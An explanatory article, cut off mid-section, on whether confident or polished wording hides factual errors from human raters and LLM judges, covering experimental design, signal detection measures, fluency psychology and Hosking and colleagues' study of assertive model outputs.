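# Do polished answers hide factual errors? What human raters and LLM judges catch when only the presentation changes

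## What does it mean for presentation to hide an error, and how can it be measured?

People and, increasingly, other language models grade the answers that language models write. Presentation hides an error when these graders catch it less often in confident, fluent or neatly laid-out prose than in plain words.

Suppose someone asks why pasta takes longer to cook on a high mountain. Here is a plain answer:

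> Air pressure is lower high up, so water boils at a lower temperature there. At sea level it boils at 100 °C. On top of Mount Everest it boils at about 85 °C. The pasta sits in cooler water, so it takes longer.

And here is a polished one:

> Air pressure falls with altitude, and the boiling point of water falls with it, from 100 °C at sea level to about 85 °C at the summit of Mount Everest. Pasta at altitude therefore cooks in cooler water and takes longer.

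Water at the summit of Everest boils at roughly 70 °C. The 85 in both versions is a planted error, a false statement that an experimenter deliberately puts into an otherwise correct answer to know exactly where it is. The two versions make the same claims but differ in assertiveness (how confidently and authoritatively an answer states its claims) and probably in processing fluency (how easy a text feels to read and take in). A third version could add a heading and bullet points. "Polish" covers all of these differences, so an experimenter who wants to know which one matters has to vary them one at a time.

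### Why the graders matter

Developers compare models by the scores that graders give them, so a grader who misses the 85 °C error makes the model look more accurate than it is. The same scores are also used in training. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, describe human ratings as the usual yardstick for open-ended answers and, increasingly, as a training objective. Most raters are crowd raters, paid online workers without special training. Some studies use expert raters, chosen by the researchers for their education or knowledge, though the definition of an expert varies considerably between studies.

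Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model, which gives answers a score that stands in for human preference. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, list its uses as further training of a language model, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and evaluation. Developers may instead ask a general-purpose language model, called an LLM judge, to grade an answer or choose the better of two. If human raters, reward models or LLM judges penalise an error less when the answer is polished, training on their scores will favour polish over factual accuracy.

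### The crossed design

An experiment that could show this needs four versions of every item.

| | Plain version | Polished version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (85 °C) | How many raters flag it? | How many raters flag it? |
| Correct answer (70 °C) | How many raters flag it? | How many raters flag it? |

Each question has four versions of its answer, which combine correct or wrong content with plain or polished presentation and keep everything else the same. Each rater sees only one version per question, because someone who has already read the plain pasta answer will recognise the 85 °C in the polished one and carry over their first judgement. The usual solution is to rotate the versions across questions, so that every rater contributes to all four conditions without seeing the same question twice. An LLM judge can grade all four versions of the same answer if each grading starts in a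 fresh session, since it then has no memory of the others.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to test LLM judges in *Beyond Accuracy*. The judges audited restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one. Chen and colleagues varied the account of checking steps that came with each recommendation and the labels on the evidence, and kept every other character identical.

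Without the correct answers in the bottom row, a rater who flags everything would appear to be very good at catching errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes a clean copy of each scientific paper for this reason, along with three copies containing planted errors of three severities, from subtle to blatant. Severity matters because presentation can't make a difference if everyone catches an error or nobody does. An experiment with only such errors will find no effect of polish, whether or not one exists.

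### Detection, false alarms and willingness to object

Three quantities can be calculated from the table. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that a rater or judge marks as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct answers marked as wrong. The detection gap is the detection rate on plain versions minus the detection rate on polished versions of the same wrong answers, so a positive gap means that the rater or judge catches more errors in the plain versions.

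A gap on its own could mean that polished prose makes true and false answers look more alike, or that raters can tell them apart as well as before but object less often to anything well written. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, separates these two explanations. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain that a person judges each trial from an internal impression, which here is how dubious the answer seems. Wrong answers seem more dubious on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap. The person says "wrong" whenever the impression passes a cut-off, called the criterion. Polish could push the two groups closer together, or it could move the cut-off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human monitoring of AI systems in the same terms.

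Two formulas turn the rates into measures of these two things:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

"Hits" is the detection rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is how far apart the wrong and correct answers seem to the rater, and it is 0 when the rater cannot tell them apart. The measure c is where the rater sets the cut-off for calling an answer wrong. It is 0 when the rater leans neither way and positive when the rater is reluctant to call anything wrong.

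In a hypothetical example, raters flag 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones when the text is plain, compared with 40% and 8% when it is polished.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Polished | 40% | 8% | 1.15 | 0.83 |

For the plain versions, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84. Subtracting gives a d′ of about 1.10, and averaging and flipping the sign gives a c of about 0.29. For the polished versions, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(8%) is −1.41, which gives a d′ of 1.15 and a c of 0.83. The raters tell right from wrong about equally well in both conditions, so the 20-percentage-point drop in detection comes from their being less willing to object to the polished versions.

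If the false alarm rate on polished text instead stays at 20% and everything else is the same, the detection gap is still 20 points, but d′ falls to 0.59. In this case the raters really have become worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones. An experiment that showed raters only wrong answers could not distinguish the two cases, which probably call for different remedies. A rater who has become too lenient might improve with an instruction to be stricter, or a reward for each error found. A rater who can no longer see the difference needs more knowledge, more time or a reference to check against. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items towards the end of a shift. The cause is usually a change in their cut-off, so remedies for failing perception would not help.

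A moved cut-off can do harm. In the invented example, raters accept 60 of every 100 polished wrong answers, against 40 of every 100 plain ones, and a reward model trained on those verdicts will learn from all 60. Overall accuracy can hide this completely. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, raters reading plain text accept 40 wrong answers and flag 180 correct ones, for a total of 220 mistakes. With polished text they accept 60 wrong answers and flag 72 correct ones, for a total of 132, so their overall accuracy rises even though they miss 50% more errors.

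Published values of c are not always directly comparable, because researchers differ in which response they count as "yes". Here, as in the work of Chen and colleagues, "yes" means calling the answer wrong. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep an answer fixed and vary the explanation beside it. They count accepting the answer as "yes", which reverses the sign of c but does not change d′.

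Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of the cut-off only if both groups of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, and yes/no answers cannot show whether they do. Graded answers, such as "definitely wrong" and "probably wrong", can show this because each step on the scale acts as a separate cut-off. Another problem is that z is infinite if a judge catches every error. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms and 1 to the number of trials of each kind, so 20 catches out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 98%.

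### Missed errors and outweighed errors

So far the rater has judged directly whether an answer is wrong. In much real grading, the rater instead sees two answers and picks the better one.

Suppose a rater compares the plain pasta answer, which gives the correct 70 °C, with the polished one, which gives 85 °C. This is a style-conflict pair, a correct answer in a plainer style set against a wrong answer in a more polished one. If the rater picks the polished answer, they may not have known at what temperature water boils on Everest, which makes this a missed error. Or they may have spotted the wrong figure, decided that it hardly matters to someone cooking pasta, and liked the clearer explanation. That would be an outweighed error, one the rater noticed but judged less important than the answer's style or length. The choice is the same in both cases, so collecting more choices of this kind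 can't distinguish missed errors from outweighed ones.

An error is hidden, in the ordinary sense, only if the rater misses it. A rater who notices the error but decides that other qualities outweigh it is making a judgment about priorities, which a developer can change by telling raters that accuracy comes first. That instruction may have no effect on a rater who missed the error.

In signal detection theory, a choice between two options involves no cut-off, so the share of correct choices measures how well someone tells right from wrong, provided they don't favour either option beforehand. A preference for polished prose violates this condition when the polished answer is always the wrong one. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct their test pairs this way in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, giving the wrong answers assertive wording, invented citations or professional formatting, while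 leaving the correct ones bare or making them hesitant. Such pairs can show whether a judge still picks the correct answer when style works against it. Measuring how much of the judge's failure is due to style also requires the same pairs with both answers in the same style, and preferably the reverse pairs, with the polish on the correct answer.

Asking raters directly about errors avoids most of this problem. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd raters mark whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, and a separate group give each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji likewise propose rating accuracy and other qualities separately, because a single score merges them.

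A rater who says "yes" may still be right by accident. They could flag the pasta answer because they wrongly believe that water boils at 90 °C at sea level. A good experiment therefore also has raters say where the error is. Chen and colleagues check whether a judge that rejects a bad recommendation names the criterion the recommendation broke. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges by the reasons they give, since it is easy to get a flag for the wrong reason.

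Asking people directly whether an answer contains errors alerts them that it may, and someone looking for errors probably reads more closely than someone choosing a favourite. Detection rates from direct questions are therefore likely to be higher than those of raters in their usual work.

### When the content does not stay identical

All of this assumes that the two versions make the same claims. That is easiest to ensure when only the layout changes, since an experimenter can add bullet points and bold type without changing any words. It is much harder with tone and length, where the content can change as well in at least four ways.

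Adding a citation changes an answer's content as well as its presentation. One of the templates that Yin and colleagues use to make a wrong answer look authoritative credits it to an invented 2025 study by a researcher at MIT. The answer then contains a second false statement, that a study exists and reported this finding, and a reader who cannot look the study up has some reason to take it as evidence. A judge that accepts the answer may have responded to this apparent evidence, which is a different failing from being swayed by confident prose.

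Removing a caveat changes what a sentence claims. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give the example of a radiology report that lists a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding. A language model asked only to paraphrase the sentence stated the disease as the cause. The paraphrase could be false even if the original was correct. This complicates studies of assertiveness, because sounding more certain partly means claiming more. Testing with a wrong figure reduces the problem somewhat, since 85 °C is wrong whether or not it is hedged. But "it may boil at around 85 °C" is still a weaker claim than "it boils at 85 °C", so a rater who flags only the second is not necessarily being inconsistent.

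Shorter versions tend to drop claims. A summary of the pasta answer might well leave out Everest, and the planted error with it. A text with fewer claims also has fewer places to be wrong. Comparing long and short answers is fair only if both contain the planted error and the long version adds nothing else false. Even then, the reader has more to check in the long one.

Finally, the true error rate can change. Some experimenters have a model write new answers, under instructions to sound confident or cautious, instead of rewriting a fixed answer. The confident answers may then contain more mistakes than the cautious ones, or fewer. If raters flag 30% of one set and 20% of the other, the difference could reflect bias or accurate grading. Hosking and colleagues, who used such instructions, saw this problem and checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. Rewriting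 a fixed answer reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a language model told to polish the pasta answer may correct the 85 without saying so.

A model that rewrites a text to change one attribute tends to change others too, for instance by fixing typos. Reber and colleagues propose a partial remedy for studies of reward models. They have the model rewrite the text and then reverse the change, and they compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Because the model has rewritten both versions, side effects such as corrected typos cancel out. The method works if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and simply add to the score. A model that drops caveats when making a text more confident, and does not restore them when reversing the change, would break the first condition. For planted errors, it seems safer to list the claims in each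 version and compare them one by one, with a person confirming that the error is still there and that no new one has appeared.

### How many judgments it takes

Small studies of this question can easily come up empty. Suppose raters catch 60% of errors in plain text and 50% in polished text, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The standard approximation for the number of judgments per condition is

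n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.60 − 0.50)² ≈ 384

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. A slightly more careful formula gives 388, so about 390 is a fair working figure. These are judgments of wrong answers only. Equal numbers of correct answers bring the four cells to about 1,560. The size of the gap matters enormously: 60% against 40% takes only about 95 judgments per condition, and 60% against 55% takes more than 1,500.

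The formula also treats judgments as independent, which they seldom are. Twenty raters who read the same pasta answer all face the same obscure fact about Everest, and a suspicious rater will be suspicious of every answer. If each item gets 20 judgments and the correlation between judgments of the same item is only 0.1, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to roughly 1,130 per condition. Using the same items in both versions offsets part of this increase, since a hard error is hard in either style, but polish may still matter more for some items than for others. Repeating an identical prompt to an LLM judge adds even less information than adding another human rater. Chen and colleagues collect 4,560 judgments from 19 items, so they treat the item as the unit in their statistics.

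Showing that d′ has stayed the same is harder than showing that detection has dropped. With 390 independent judgments in each of the four cells, the invented example above would give a difference in d′ of 0.06, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.29. That sample would be large enough to establish the 20-point detection gap, but it could not rule out a modest real loss in the ability to tell correct from incorrect.

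## Why would wording affect whether a reader notices that something is false?

Psychologists have suggested several reasons why wording might affect whether a reader notices an error. Readers may take ease of reading as a sign of truth, or a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. A good first impression of the writer may affect how they judge the rest of the text. They may also check less carefully when nothing looks wrong. Less checking should make readers worse at telling true from false, whereas under the other explanations they should mainly object less to polished text, whether or not it is true.

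### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Schwarz (2018) describes two ways of judging a claim. A reader can work through the relevant details, which takes effort, or go by how easily the claim reads. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) suggest that people search their memory first and rely on a feeling if they don't find the answer. Their example is the claim that the liquid metal in a thermometer is magnesium. Someone who remembers that it is mercury can reject the claim at once, but someone who remembers only their chemistry teacher has little to go on except how the claim feels.

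Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, explain why text that is easy to read might feel true. Familiar material is easier to read than new material, so people take ease as a sign that they have met a claim before. They then infer that other people probably believe it too, and that a widely believed claim is probably true. Each step is reasonable, but the reasoning fails when the ease comes from something unrelated to the claim. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list several such sources, including contrast, handwriting, fonts, sound quality and a familiar accent.

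Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied only the colour of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Half the statements were false, and half named well-known cities while the rest named obscure ones. Blue and red text stood out clearly, while green, yellow and light blue text was harder to see. The students judged the harder-to-see statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the clearer ones true more often than chance.

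The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with an average of about 0.49 for repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process. Some later experiments on legibility, however, found effects above 1. The students judged more statements "true" in a mixture of true and false ones, which suggests that they lowered their threshold for calling a statement true. We would need separate rates for the true and false statements to know whether the students also became worse at telling them apart.

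Rhyme seems to work similarly. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh took unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", and wrote a non-rhyming version of each ("alcohol unmasks"). The study used 30 sayings, according to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, and 100 participants, according to Coglode's *Rhyming statements that you hear, they are seen as more sincere*. Participants judged the rhyming versions to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. Such sayings aren't clearly true or false, so the experiment cannot show that rhyme hides errors. The rhyming versions' advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned participants to separate style from meaning, which suggests that people can partly correct for style if they know to.

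Knowledge also limits the effect but doesn't always prevent it. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) describe earlier research in which checking false statements for accuracy stopped repetition from making them more believable, but only when participants already knew something about the subject. Other experiments have found that repetition increases belief even among people who know the right answer.

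### Confidence and first impressions

People who know a subject usually sound surer of themselves than people who are guessing, so a reader who can't check a claim may use the writer's tone as evidence. This works only if the tone varies with the writer's knowledge. If a language model states a correct figure and an incorrect one with equal assurance, its tone doesn't help the reader tell them apart, and a reader who relies on it will accept both. Experiments with assertive model answers test this effect directly, unlike the older studies of fluency.

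A first impression could affect how a reader judges the rest of an answer. The halo effect is the tendency to let one good quality raise the judgment of other qualities. A reader might decide from the opening lines that the writer is intelligent, and then treat an odd figure as a slip or assume their own memory is wrong. A related idea is attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. A reader might judge whether the writer seems competent, which is much easier than judging whether the answer is accurate.

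Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, reports that 86% of 110 Stanford undergraduates admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. His first experiment tested whether this works. In it, 71 students each read an excerpt from an application to study English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective in some copies with its longest synonym in a thesaurus, and every third such word in others. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the original excerpts averaged 0.67, the moderately complicated ones −0.17 and the most complicated ones −2.1.

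Clumsy synonyms might explain that result, so Oppenheimer tried other methods. He gave each of 39 students one of two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, and they rated the author of the simpler translation as more intelligent. In another experiment he replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones, and the average rating of its author's intelligence rose from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7. A hard-to-read font lowered the rating of an unchanged essay from 4.50 to 4.04.

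These results count against the idea that sophisticated vocabulary automatically impresses readers. They fit the fluency explanation, because the long words made the text harder to read. But polishing an answer does not always make it easier to read. The plain pasta answer has short sentences and could well be easier to read than the polished one. An experimenter studying fluency should therefore measure how easy readers find each version, as Oppenheimer did in his first three experiments.

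In Oppenheimer's last experiment, 27 students read an essay in either normal print or the faint, streaky print of a printer low on toner. Those with the faint copy, however, rated the author as more intelligent, at 5.0 against 4.0. Oppenheimer suggests that they knew why the text was hard to read and overcorrected for it. Readers who attribute smooth prose to a language model might similarly discount the smoothness, or even hold it against the answer.

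The evidence is weaker than you might expect from the number of experiments. Oppenheimer reports that complexity had a significant effect at the 5% level in the first experiment, but his test statistic, F(2, 70) = 2.46, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. None of the experiments asked students to find an error. They show that presentation can change what readers think of an author, but for a halo effect to hide errors, that opinion would also have to make readers less likely to notice a false statement.

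### Checking less when nothing looks wrong

Checking takes effort, and most of what people read is accurate enough that they can usually skip checking. Pantazi and colleagues describe a general tendency to treat new information as true. Under this explanation, readers check properly only when something seems wrong, and smooth text gives them fewer reasons to check.

If someone asks how many of each animal Moses brought aboard the Ark, most people answer "two", even though they know that Noah built it. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Song and Schwarz think the best-supported explanation is that readers first roughly compare what they read with what they know, and look closely only if they find a mismatch. People miss the error because Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. When researchers replace Moses with Nixon, people notice.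 Readers may miss the planted error in the pasta answer for the same reason, since 85 °C is below 100 °C, as it should be, whereas 8 °C would look absurd.

Song and Schwarz tested whether legibility affects this process. They asked 32 undergraduates a control question, which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, and then the Moses question. About half read both questions in black Arial, and the rest read them in a grey script font that other students had rated harder to read. The instructions warned everyone that some questions might be faulty, gave an example, and told them to write "can't say" in such cases.

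| Answer | Easy font (17 people) | Hard font (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moses question: "two" | 15 | 8 |
| Moses question: "can't say" | 1 | 6 |
| Moses question: "don't know" | 1 | 1 |
| Control question: Switzerland | 15 | 8 |
| Control question: "can't say" | 0 | 0 |
| Control question: another country or "don't know" | 2 | 7 |

Of the classic experiments, this one is the closest to the question of hidden errors, because it changes only the legibility of the text. People flagged the error 6% of the time in the easy font and 40% of the time in the hard one, a gap of 34 percentage points, if "can't say" counts as flagging it. Nobody flagged the control question in either font, so by this measure people were better at telling a faulty question from a sound one when the print was hard to read.

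The table can also be read as showing that the hard font made people equally hesitant about the faulty question and the sound one. On both questions, 2 of 17 people in the easy font and 7 of 15 in the hard font did not give the obvious answer. But six of the seven hard-font readers who did not answer "two" recognised that the Moses question was faulty, while the seven who did not answer "Switzerland" gave a wrong country or said they didn't know.

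Both readings are consistent with the idea that hard-to-read text makes people doubt their first answer, and that what they find when they look again depends on what they know. The same doubt could therefore make raters better at telling true answers from false ones if they have to identify the error, and shift their threshold for trusting an answer if they only report whether they trust it. However, the control question was about a different subject, and the same question with Noah's name in it would have been a better control.

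The groups were also very small. Song and Schwarz report p < .01 for the difference in "can't say" answers, but an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 0.03. Their second experiment asked 60 participants, "In the biblical story, what was Joshua swallowed by?" (Jonah was the one swallowed). The share who answered "whale" or "fish" was 47% in the easy font and 23% in the hard one. The share who wrote "can't say" was 23% in the easy font and 40% in the hard one, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own.

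### Attempts to repeat the font results

Two later groups repeated the Moses experiment and got different results. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) asked 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston the Moses question, without warning them about faulty questions. In *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024) recruited crowd workers and kept the warning. Their preregistered student project has not been peer reviewed.

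| Experiment | People analysed | Warned about faulty questions | Fell for the illusion, easy font | Fell for the illusion, hard font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Schwarz, Moses | 32 | Yes | 88% | 53% |
| Song and Schwarz, Joshua | 60 | Yes | 47% | 23% |
| Meyer and colleagues, Moses | 539 | No | 69% | 66% |
| Allen and colleagues, Moses | 51 | Yes | 92% | 69% |

If the two groups in Boston were about the same size, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of roughly ±8 points. That is compatible with no effect, but not with anything close to the original 35-point difference. Allen and colleagues found a 23-point difference with p = 0.04, although an exact test gives about 0.08. They compared only the answers to the Moses question, so we can't tell from their result whether the hard font also made people more hesitant about questions that contained no error.

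The warning might explain the disagreement, since a reader who knows that some questions are faulty has a reason to act on a vague sense that something is wrong. A rater whose job is to find errors is closer to that situation than someone filling in a survey before a fireworks display. But the three positive results come from the three smallest samples, and small experiments are more likely to produce large effects by chance. A large experiment that warned only half of its participants could distinguish between these explanations.

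Meyer and colleagues' paper mainly tested the broader claim that hard-to-read print makes people think more carefully. The best-known evidence for this claim came from three maths problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the original experiment, 40 Princeton students solved an average of 1.90 problems in a normal font and 2.45 in a hard-to-read one.

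Meyer and colleagues combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people in total. People solved an average of 1.43 problems in the normal font and 1.42 in the hard-to-read one. The 95% confidence interval for the hard font's effect ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more. The original effect came entirely from one of the three problems, on which the students who read the normal font did unusually badly. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit.

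People took slightly longer with the hard-to-read font, averaging 53 seconds versus 50 in the four experiments that measured time. But Meyer and colleagues found little reason to think people used the extra time to reason more carefully. One experiment found no change in pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, and another found no drop in people's confidence in their answers.

These results weaken the main explanation for the Moses result, that difficult text triggers careful thinking. The Moses result could still hold, because noticing the wrong name requires only remembering Noah, while the maths problems require working out an answer. The results also do not affect Reber and Schwarz's finding, which does not depend on anyone thinking harder.

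### What each explanation predicts

The invented raters from the earlier example, who flag 60% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones in plain text, can show how the explanations differ. In the first case, polish makes every answer seem half a standard deviation less dubious, which is roughly what should happen if readers treat ease, confidence or a good first impression as evidence for whatever they are reading. Wrong and correct answers stay as far apart as before, so d′ does not change.

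If polish makes some answers much more convincing than others for reasons unrelated to their accuracy, it also adds noise. When its effect varies between answers with a standard deviation of s, and the original impressions have a standard deviation of 1, the result is

d′ (polished) = d′ (plain) / √(1 + s²)

so an s of 0.5 reduces d′ from 1.10 to 0.98.

Now suppose that polish leads raters to check half as many answers and accept the rest unread. They then flag 30% of wrong answers instead of 60%, and 10% of correct answers instead of 20%. They have lost some of their ability to tell wrong from right, although the drop in flagged correct answers can look like leniency.

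| Hypothetical effect of polish | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain version) | 60% | 20% | 1.10 |
| Every answer seems 0.5 standard deviations less dubious | 40% | 9% | 1.10 |
| The same on average, but varying between answers (s = 0.5) | 41% | 12% | 0.98 |
| Raters check half as many answers | 30% | 10% | 0.76 |

An experimenter therefore can't tell from a falling false alarm rate alone whether raters have moved their cut-off or are checking less, and needs d′ as well. Reading times would help, since raters who check less should also finish sooner. Separate results for people who know the relevant fact and people who don't would also help. A rater who doesn't know the temperature at which water boils on Everest can't tell a true answer from a false one, however carefully they read, so checking less can't make them worse at it. This is one reason studies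 comparing experts with novices matter.

A halo could also act after the reader has noticed the error. The result would be an outweighed error, which can affect overall ratings even if the detection rate stays the same.

### From short statements to long answers

All of these experiments used short texts written by people, and many tested only students, so applying their results to a long answer from a language model is an inference. The effects could be larger there, because a long answer contains many claims and a reader saves more effort by not checking them. They could also be smaller, because a knowledgeable reader has more chances to notice something that does not fit and become suspicious.

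The font experiments also made text harder to read than normal, whereas polish is supposed to make it easier. In the first Moses experiment, 88% of people fell for the illusion in ordinary Arial, so smoother text could not have raised the figure much. Polish may also have less effect on people who read fluent model answers every day. Oppenheimer cites research showing that fluency has its strongest effect when the ease is surprising, and these readers may no longer be surprised by it.

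## Do people miss more errors when an answer sounds sure of itself?

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone on longer answers written by language models. They added hidden instructions to the requests, telling the model to sound either cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic, or authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic well. In two other versions, they asked for simple words, as if for a child, or for long words and technical terms. They added no instruction for a baseline set of answers.

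The requests were for a summary of a news article, a product description or a set of how-to steps. Five models from 2023, including Meta's Llama 2 and two versions of Cohere's Command, produced 1,500 outputs. Crowd raters recruited through Prolific, who did not see the hidden instructions, marked each output for seven kinds of error. A separate group rated how assertive and how complex the outputs were. Their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, although outputs in simple language were also rated less assertive.

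Hosking and colleagues told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the raters probably had little time for it. The researchers paid £0.60 per pair of outputs, and median pay across their experiments was just over £13 an hour. At that rate, a rater spent less than three minutes reading a request and two outputs and checking each output for seven kinds of error.

### What the raters and the authors found

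The table compares the raters' marks for factual errors with the authors' own check of 300 outputs. It leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Hidden instruction | Factual error rate, crowd raters | Factual error rate, authors | Crowd rate as a share of the authors' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
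| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The authors found about twice as many errors in the assertive outputs as in the cautious ones, while the crowd raters found less than a third as many. Complexity had no such effect. The crowd rate was about a fifth of the authors' rate for simple language and about a quarter for complex language, which is close to the baseline.

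The results were similar for outputs that misrepresented the request, for example by changing a detail of the article they summarised. The crowd rate was 58% of the authors' rate for cautious outputs, 33% for the baseline and 13% for assertive outputs. Raters could find these errors by comparing two texts on the screen, so a lack of outside knowledge can't fully explain why they missed them.

### Why the ratios are only upper limits

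It is tempting to read the last column of the table as a detection rate, but it would be one only if the raters never flagged a correct output. If e is the true error rate, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

share of outputs flagged = e × D + (1 − e) × F

and dividing by e gives

crowd rate / true error rate = D + F × (1 − e) / e

The second term cannot be negative, so D can be no higher than the ratio. Suppose raters wrongly flagged 4% of the correct cautious outputs. Correct outputs made up 87.5% of the cautious set, so these false alarms would account for 3.5 of the 7.1 percentage points. The remaining 3.6 points would give a detection rate of 29% instead of 57%.

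Hosking and colleagues did not report false alarm rates, so the size of the detection gap between cautious and assertive outputs is uncertain, and we can't calculate d′ or c. The gap would be 48 points if there were no false alarms. If raters flagged correct and wrong outputs equally often, detection would be 7.1% for cautious outputs and 2.2% for assertive ones, a gap of 5 points. In that case, raters would have been guessing in both conditions and flagging outputs more often when the tone was hesitant.

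The percentages also describe group verdicts. In the first part of their study, Hosking and colleagues took the majority of four raters' marks on each output, splitting ties, and they used a similar procedure here. If each rater independently had a 30% chance of noticing an error, the combined verdict would catch only about 22% of errors, so individual raters may have caught somewhat more than the ratios suggest.

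### How firm the result is

The authors checked few outputs in each condition. The counts below fit their percentages, but they are inferred and should be checked against the released data. The intervals are rough and probably too narrow, because they treat the outputs as independent even though several models answered each request.

| Hidden instruction | Outputs the authors checked (inferred) | Factual errors they found (inferred) | 95% interval for the error rate | 95% interval for the crowd rate as a share of it |
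|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 48 | 6 | 6% to 25% | 23% to over 100% |
| None (baseline) | 59 | 12 | 12% to 32% | 10% to 45% |
| Sound assertive | 57 | 14 | 15% to 37% | 4% to 22% |
| Use simple language | 60 | 15 | 16% to 37% | 11% to 39% |
| Use complex language | 59 | 11 | 11% to 30% | 11% to 50% |

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one between the cautious and assertive outputs, but it could fairly easily produce the difference between the assertive outputs and the baseline. The evidence that raters object more to hesitant answers than to assertive ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that an assertive tone hides errors an ordinary tone would reveal. The intervals for simple and complex language are also too wide to rule out a moderate effect of complexity.

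One part of the result depends less on the authors' small sample. The crowd raters flagged the cautious outputs about three times as often as the assertive ones. If they were grading accurately, the cautious outputs would contain about three times as many errors as the assertive ones, but the authors found half as many.

The bigger problem is that the content changed along with the tone. Hosking and colleagues did not plant errors, and each instruction produced a new answer. For example, when asked how to make sloe gin under the cautious instruction, the larger Command model gave a disclaimer that it knew little about the drink, then described ordinary gin and wrongly stated that distilling removes the alcohol. Under the assertive instruction, it gave a recipe that boils the sloes with sugar and water. These answers share almost no claims, so a rater who flagged one and not the other might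 have been responding to the facts.

The errors in assertive outputs may also have been harder to spot. A wrong quantity halfway through a confident recipe takes more effort to check than a strange statement in a short, vague answer. The authors noticed that the cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which would explain their lower error rate.

Refusals could also have skewed the comparison. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the remaining cautious outputs may have come disproportionately from easier requests. Including the refusals did not substantially change the authors' conclusions.

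Finally, the authors used their own labels as the reference, and they acknowledge that these are not strictly unbiased. They had written the hidden instructions, so they could probably recognise an assertive output. If they examined assertive outputs more suspiciously than cautious ones, the raters' failure would look worse than it was.

### First impressions and overall scores

In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some outputs next to the wrong request, such as a summary next to an article it did not summarise. They told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but raters still marked more factual errors in the mismatched outputs. This looks like a reverse halo effect, in which an obvious fault makes everything else seem less trustworthy.

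Refusals lowered overall quality scores the most, while factual errors lowered them much less. A separate group had looked for errors, so the people who scored quality may have missed the factual errors, or they may have noticed them and not cared much. When the same raters looked for errors first and then scored quality, their scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error. Missed errors therefore probably explain part of why factual errors lowered the scores so little, although a list of errors may also persuade people that errors matter more.

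More assertive outputs also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may raise the score, or better answers may sound more assertive.

### Adding doubt to a fixed answer

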